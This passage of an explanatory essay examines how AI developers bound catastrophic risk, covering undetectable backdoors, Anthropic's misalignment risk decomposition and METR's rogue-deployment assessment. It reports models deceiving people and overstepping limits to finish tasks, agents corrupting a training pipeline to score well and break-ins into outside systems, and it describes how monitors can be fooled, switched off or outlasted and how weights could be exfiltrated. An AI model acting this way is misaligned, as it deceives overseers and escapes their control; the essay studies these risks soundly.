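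The second construction defeats that inspector too. It applies to a simple training method called random Fourier features, which starts from random numbers. The malicious trainer follows the method exactly but picks numbers with a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting classifier from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and training data. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on such assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

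This limits proof as well as inspection. An efficient verifier that never certifies a backdoored classifier can certify almost no clean ones either. If it certified 30% of the clean ones, anyone could use it to tell the two apart some of the time, which no efficient method can do. A verifier with unlimited time could still succeed.

None of this shows that ordinary training produces undetectable mechanisms. The construction needs someone who chooses the random numbers to hide a secret key, and a normal training run has neither. The result that covers full access to the weights applies only to random Fourier features and a similar network with one hidden layer, not to large language models. It proves that undetectable backdoors can exist but doesn't show how common they are. The result matters most to a developer that can't trust whoever trained the model, possibly including an AI system that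 runs part of the training.

Such a developer can check the training instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest methods by which a trainer can prove that it ran the agreed procedure, with random numbers that the customer supplied or that several parties generated together. They also show that signature-type backdoors can survive a little extra training afterwards, so that is a less reliable safeguard. Even a perfect check of the training would rule out only tampering, because a model could pass it and still have harmful tendencies that the agreed procedure itself produced.

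## How do separate bounds combine into a claim about risk?

A developer may have one bound on what a model can do, another on how often it misbehaves and a third on how often its safeguards fail. None of these is a bound on risk, so the developer has to combine them to compare the risk with a threshold. The arithmetic is simple, but the result is valid only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

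### Adding and multiplying

If a catastrophe could happen in several ways, its probability is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Eight pathways with a probability of at most 0.1% each give a total of at most 0.8%. This holds even if the pathways are related, because overlap can only make the true probability lower than the sum. The list must be complete, however, so the developer needs a ninth term for pathways nobody has thought of.

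Chances of error add up in the same way. If each of the eight bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 40%. To cap that chance at 5%, the developer needs 99.4% confidence in each bound, which takes about 70% more clean tests per pathway than the rule of three requires.

Within one pathway, several things usually have to go wrong together. The probability that A, B and C all happen is

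P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Suppose there is at most a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, at most a 10% chance that it attempts serious harm if it is misaligned, and at most a 10% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it if it does. The chance that all three happen is then at most 0.1%.

The word "given" matters because safeguards that miss 10% of test attacks might miss most attacks by a misaligned model that has planned around them, which would put the last factor far above 10%. If the developer knows only that A, B and C each have a probability of at most 10%, the upper bound on the probability of all three happening is also 10%, which is 100 times weaker than 0.1%, because they might always happen together.

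The gap in Anthropic's classifiers on its contractor platforms involved two related failures, since one setting switched off both the blocking and the logging. If someone had put the chance of each failure at 1% and multiplied them, they would have got 1 in 10,000, but with a shared setting the chance of both is 1 in 100. Similarly, all four incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems happened in exercises built by the same evaluation partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anyone who treated each exercise as an independent risk would therefore have underestimated the chance of several failures.

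### When the argument itself may be wrong

These calculations take for granted that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that for very unlikely disasters this can be the weakest part of the estimate. One of their cases is the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would not destroy the Earth. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the argument contains a serious mistake is probably much higher than that. They therefore split the probability in two:

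P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm, if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm, if flawed).

If the argument is flawed, nobody can rely on the low figure, so the estimate goes back to what a reasonable person would have believed without the argument, not to certainty that the harm will happen.

Take the three factors of 10% again, which give a risk of 0.1%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk in that case is 10%. The total is

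0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.095% + 0.5%,

or about 0.6%, six times the original figure. More than four-fifths of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

This affects where a developer should put its effort. If it halved all three factors, the product would fall to an eighth, but the total would fall only from 0.6% to 0.51%. If it instead halved the chance of a flaw, for instance by paying outsiders to look for one, the total would fall to about 0.35%.

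By this arithmetic, very strict thresholds look out of reach. If the risk is 10% when the argument is flawed, a developer that wants to stay below 0.1%, the example threshold that Clymer and colleagues give, needs the chance of a flaw to be below 1%, even if the risk is zero when the argument is sound. For the threshold of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in a million, and no argument about AI systems is anywhere near that reliable.

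The Next Web reports that Anthropic changed a "very low" rating in its February 2026 risk report to "low" after finding a route to harm it had not considered. One example can't establish how often arguments of this kind are flawed, but it makes a 5% chance of a flaw look rather optimistic.

### How Anthropic divides up the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 report contains the most explicit public attempt to combine such bounds. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2, and defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that the company's measures fail to prevent.

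Anthropic first lists eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could

- hold back broadly on safety research;
- sabotage particular pieces of safety research;
- plant backdoors in code to help later misaligned models;
- poison the training data of later models;
- copy its own weights out of the company and operate on its own;
- keep an unauthorised deployment running inside the company;
- undermine research at other AI developers;
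- undermine decisions within major governments.

The total risk then has three parts: risk from misalignment that arises naturally and does harm through one of the eight pathways, risk from misalignment that does harm in some other way, and risk from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately created. Anthropic calls the first part "covered risk", and most of the argument is about it.

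Anthropic divides covered risk into three parts, one for each type of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind that Anthropic has reason to think its models have. Unknown pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment appears in conditions narrow enough for both to miss. For each type, Anthropic multiplies the chance that the misalignment occurs by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that its measures fail to prevent.

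| Part of the risk | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with chance | Low |
| Pathways outside the eight | Low overall | | |
| Deliberately engineered | Low overall | | |

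Mowshowitz describes the decomposition as an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only if someone can estimate the terms. This is fair, though the identity also helps by showing which estimates are missing. The table has no rating for the harm that pervasive misalignment would do, so the bound on that row has to come entirely from the other two columns.

The ratings are also hard to add or multiply, because "low" and "very low" have no strict definitions. If "low" meant at most 1%, five parts rated "low" could add up to 5%, which a reader might no longer call low.

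### Which terms have evidence behind them

None of the terms has a numerical upper bound. Some at least rest on measurements, while others are almost entirely judgement.

Known misalignment has the most direct evidence. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so it rates the chance of occurrence as high. It argues that harm is low because the misbehaviour it has seen mostly served the task at hand and was not catastrophic. But the observed cases give only a lower bound on how bad the behaviour gets. When Anthropic gave this rating, it had not yet assessed the transcripts from the AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 pushed malicious code at a real project.

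Developers can also measure the share of harm that monitoring would prevent. For reversible harms, Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times, that some attempts would be monitored, that the monitor would catch at least one, and that the company could then respond. This argument depends heavily on the number of attempts. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents. If it recognised 80% of the harmful actions it read, it would catch each harmful action with a probability of 20%. A model that made ten attempts would be caught with a probability of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, but a model that made one attempt would usually go undetected.

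The 89% also assumes that the attempts fall at random. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. A model that used such a gap could make a hundred attempts without being seen. Anthropic also reports losses at a later stage, where software filters the alarms before people see them. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also removed most of the real ones. These figures are more useful than a rating because an outsider can use them in a calculation.

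A pattern of repeated attempts is little help when a single success is enough to cause irreversible harm, such as when a model copies its weights out of the company. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably catch and contain such harms. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models from escaping, and sees no reason to assume that it could contain the damage if Model 2 escaped.

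Anthropic rates unknown pervasive misalignment as very unlikely based on four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, an examination of how it trained the two models, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on any one argument alone, so the stronger rating depends on how the four combine. Suppose the chance of such misalignment was 10% before considering these arguments, and each argument rests on evidence that is four times as likely if the model is not misaligned. Together, the four arguments lower the chance to about 0.04% if they are independent, but only to 2.7% if they all rest on the same observation.

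The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the arguments share an assumption. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. Training may also have taught the model to do well on the alignment assessment, a concern Claude raised in a review that Anthropic included in the report.

Anthropic also judges that if pervasive misalignment existed, the company would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm. Mowshowitz disagrees, because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown must already have escaped the company's oversight. Oversight may catch most misaligned models, but the chance of prevention is again a conditional factor, so it depends on how well oversight would work against a model it has already missed. A cautious developer would assume that oversight prevents no harm in that case and base the bound on the low chance that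 pervasive misalignment occurs.

Anthropic acknowledges that its case against context-dependent misalignment is weaker. The arguments are similar, but there is less reason to expect that anyone would have noticed the signs. Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion is probably true but that the argument is little more than an appeal to past experience. He also objects to treating this as a separate category, because the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. A model misaligned in that context would fall under the weaker case and might be the more dangerous kind.

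The last two rows rest on judgement. Anthropic rates engineered misalignment as low because a saboteur would struggle to get past the company's checks and would have little motive to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and accidentally cause much worse damage.

For the pathways it didn't list, Anthropic relies on having thought carefully about what could go wrong. It is hard to see what test could support this part of the risk claim, but one partial check is whether new incidents fit the list. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents corrupted part of the company's own training pipeline, mostly as a side effect of trying to score well. Mowshowitz considers this a case of high-stakes misalignment, but it fits badly in a list built around deliberate harm. He suggests that the eight pathways would be better evidence if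 Anthropic had not had them in mind when it designed its defences, because success against them would then be some evidence about how the defences handle unforeseen threats.

### Why the rating went up

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The incidents were not catastrophic. Based on its argument, Anthropic still assessed the covered risk as "very low", but it chose the higher rating out of caution because its uncertainty had increased.

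This is the correction by Ord and colleagues, in words instead of numbers. In the worked example, allowing for a flaw in the argument raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, though none of the three factors changed. The incidents are a good reason to make that allowance. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the company noticing when its models misbehave, and it failed to notice several break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

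Mowshowitz agrees with the increase but thinks the overall risk could never have been "very low", because a total can't be smaller than its largest part and Anthropic rates engineered misalignment as "low". He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". The report can't settle whether he or Anthropic is right, because neither rating corresponds to a number.

In METR's review of this section, published in October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low but questioned the report's methodology. METR agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and expects different terms in future.

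METR's earlier reviews also judged the conclusion separately from the argument for it. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment. On automated research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said that METR would probably have disagreed with the rating of "very low" based on the February report alone. But more evidence had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Such evidence is a reasonable basis for confidence in a model that people have used for months, but it comes too late for the decision to release that model, and it is weaker evidence about the next one.

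When a reviewer accepts a safety case's conclusion but not its argument, the review is some evidence for the conclusion but very little for the method used to reach it. This matters because the company will apply that method to its next model, when the reviewer may have no independent reason to think the risk is low.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and it considers one threat, a rogue deployment. METR assessed this threat by examining whether agents had the means to start such a deployment, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed, rather than by adding up pathways.

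Because a rogue deployment needs all three, a tight upper bound on any one of them is enough to rule it out. METR could not rule out any of the three for small deployments, but it concluded that the agents lacked the means for highly robust ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains this to mean that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

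The two conclusions are different kinds of claim. "Plausibly" means that METR had no upper bound low enough to rule out an agent starting a rogue deployment. It is not a lower bound, since METR had not seen an agent start one. The conclusion about robust deployments is an upper bound on capability, and it doesn't depend on what the agents wanted.

The evidence on means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about how the companies used their agents. One of the challenges was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills an agent would need to survive a determined search.

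When assessing motive, METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on real incidents. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. But a clean record can establish little about rare behaviour, so METR was sensible not to base the upper bound on motive.

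The evidence on opportunity includes an exercise in which a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. A model in the same position has to write its notes where a monitor can read them. According to METR, the architecture of each company's best model makes it impossible to carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. This is closer to a proof than most evidence in the field, because it follows from how the models are built and not from a failed test. The argument would not cover a plan that needs little reasoning, or written reasoning that misleads the monitor.

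METR says that its broad access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. That is largely true, but it still relied on the companies for much of its information about monitoring and on their statements that they had not trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and left, which is a milder form of the problem with a developer who publishes only its clean test runs. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

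METR meant the bound to apply only for a short time. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Agents' abilities were growing so fast that METR could hardly have defended a longer-lasting bound.

### How to assess confidence in a safety case

The formula by Ord and colleagues requires an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Safety engineers have long worked on estimating this chance, though they usually express it as confidence in the argument.

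In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach, assessors check whether each step of a safety case follows from the evidence and claims beneath it. They also search for defeaters, and either answer each one or change the case. Then they list the remaining doubts and judge whether any could matter to the decision. The aim is a case in which no credible new information would change the verdict, which is a much higher standard than finding the argument persuasive.

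Under this approach, an assessor also checks whether the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that 95% of safe models would pass a review, but so would 80% of dangerous ones. A pass then raises the odds that a model is safe by a factor of only about 1.2. If only 10% of dangerous models would pass, the factor is 9.5. A pass looks equally reassuring in both cases, so the assessor has to estimate how often a dangerous model would pass.

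In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found it hard to put defensible numbers on confidence, but trying to do so improved the case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they used language models as all the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Another team can easily repeat this and inspect the reasoning, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so close agreement among them is not strong evidence that the estimate is right.

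They also propose a way to choose which defeaters to investigate first. The order matters because some doubts lower confidence in the conclusion much more than others. Suppose an argument needs three independent claims, and an assessor is 99% confident in two of them and 70% confident in the third. Confidence in the conclusion is about 69%. Removing all doubt about one of the strong claims raises that figure by less than one percentage point, while raising confidence in the weak claim to 90% raises it to 88%. In Anthropic's report, the obvious candidates to investigate first are context-dependent misalignment and the pathways outside the eight, where the evidence is weakest.

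Anthropic's case has eight main claims, and a small doubt about each adds up to a large doubt about whether all eight are true. If one claim were false, a catastrophe would not necessarily be likely, since some claims matter much more than others. But there would no longer be a basis for a precise rating, and if a company reports only that the risk is "low", its executives can't tell how uncertain that rating is.

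### Whether safety cases should decide what companies may do

By autumn 2026 many people in the AI industry were calling for slower development, and some wanted safety cases to set the pace. One popular proposal would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and to halt development until it had answered their concerns. Westover (2026) argues against this proposal in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

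His central objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects they would rarely find strong positive evidence of risk even when the risk was high, and that companies would continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval.

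The proposal's own rules could make this worse. Suppose auditors wrongly accept 30% of safety cases for dangerous models. If a company can revise and resubmit its case, and the auditors judge each version independently, the chance of a wrong approval by the third attempt is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. A company that fixes the real problem between attempts deserves approval, but one that only improves the wording might also get it.

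Westover also thinks that blocking dangerous deployments would not be enough, even if auditors could identify them perfectly. Someone could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, from a company that never deployed it. Companies would have a reason to avoid tests in which their models might behave badly. And a plan to stop just short of danger can fail if stopping is harder than expected.

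Westover would prefer rules that don't require anyone to bound the risk of a particular model, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research, or a limit on the computing power that companies use for such research. He regards the attack on Hugging Face and recent security failures as sufficient evidence that development at full speed is unsafe. This argument requires only a lower bound on danger, which incidents and tests can supply. But fixed rules treat safe and dangerous models alike, so they could also cause unnecessarily long pauses, which Westover lists among the drawbacks of safety cases.

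OpenAI is more hopeful in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. For now it offers guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

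A requirement that applies during training addresses part of Westover's objection, since it would not wait for deployment, but it doesn't address his main one. If nobody can yet write a convincing case, the requirement's effect depends on what happens when the documentation falls short, and a company that sets its own standard can always decide that the standard was too strict. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to do roughly this, changing a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless. Anthropic introduced new wording for two of its thresholds in its August report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, had the authority to request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

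Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to discuss verifying safety cases. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions. She also doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster.

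If her last point is right, better documentation will not produce a reliable bound on the risk from future models, although a bound on the agents in use at a given time, like METR's, might still be possible.

Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence itself. Rival companies could then copy safety measures that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and the public could tell careful evaluators from friendly ones. As an example, she offers a METR report she worked on about the Hugging Face attack, though it did not include the prompts or code the investigators used.

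Commercial secrecy makes it harder for readers to check the evidence, as it did when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's October assessment. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

The August risk report gave readers more information for assessing its claims. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had disclosed so much, including several alarming facts it could have withheld. But he had expected stronger arguments, and after going through the claims one at a time, he was modestly less confident that the risk was low.
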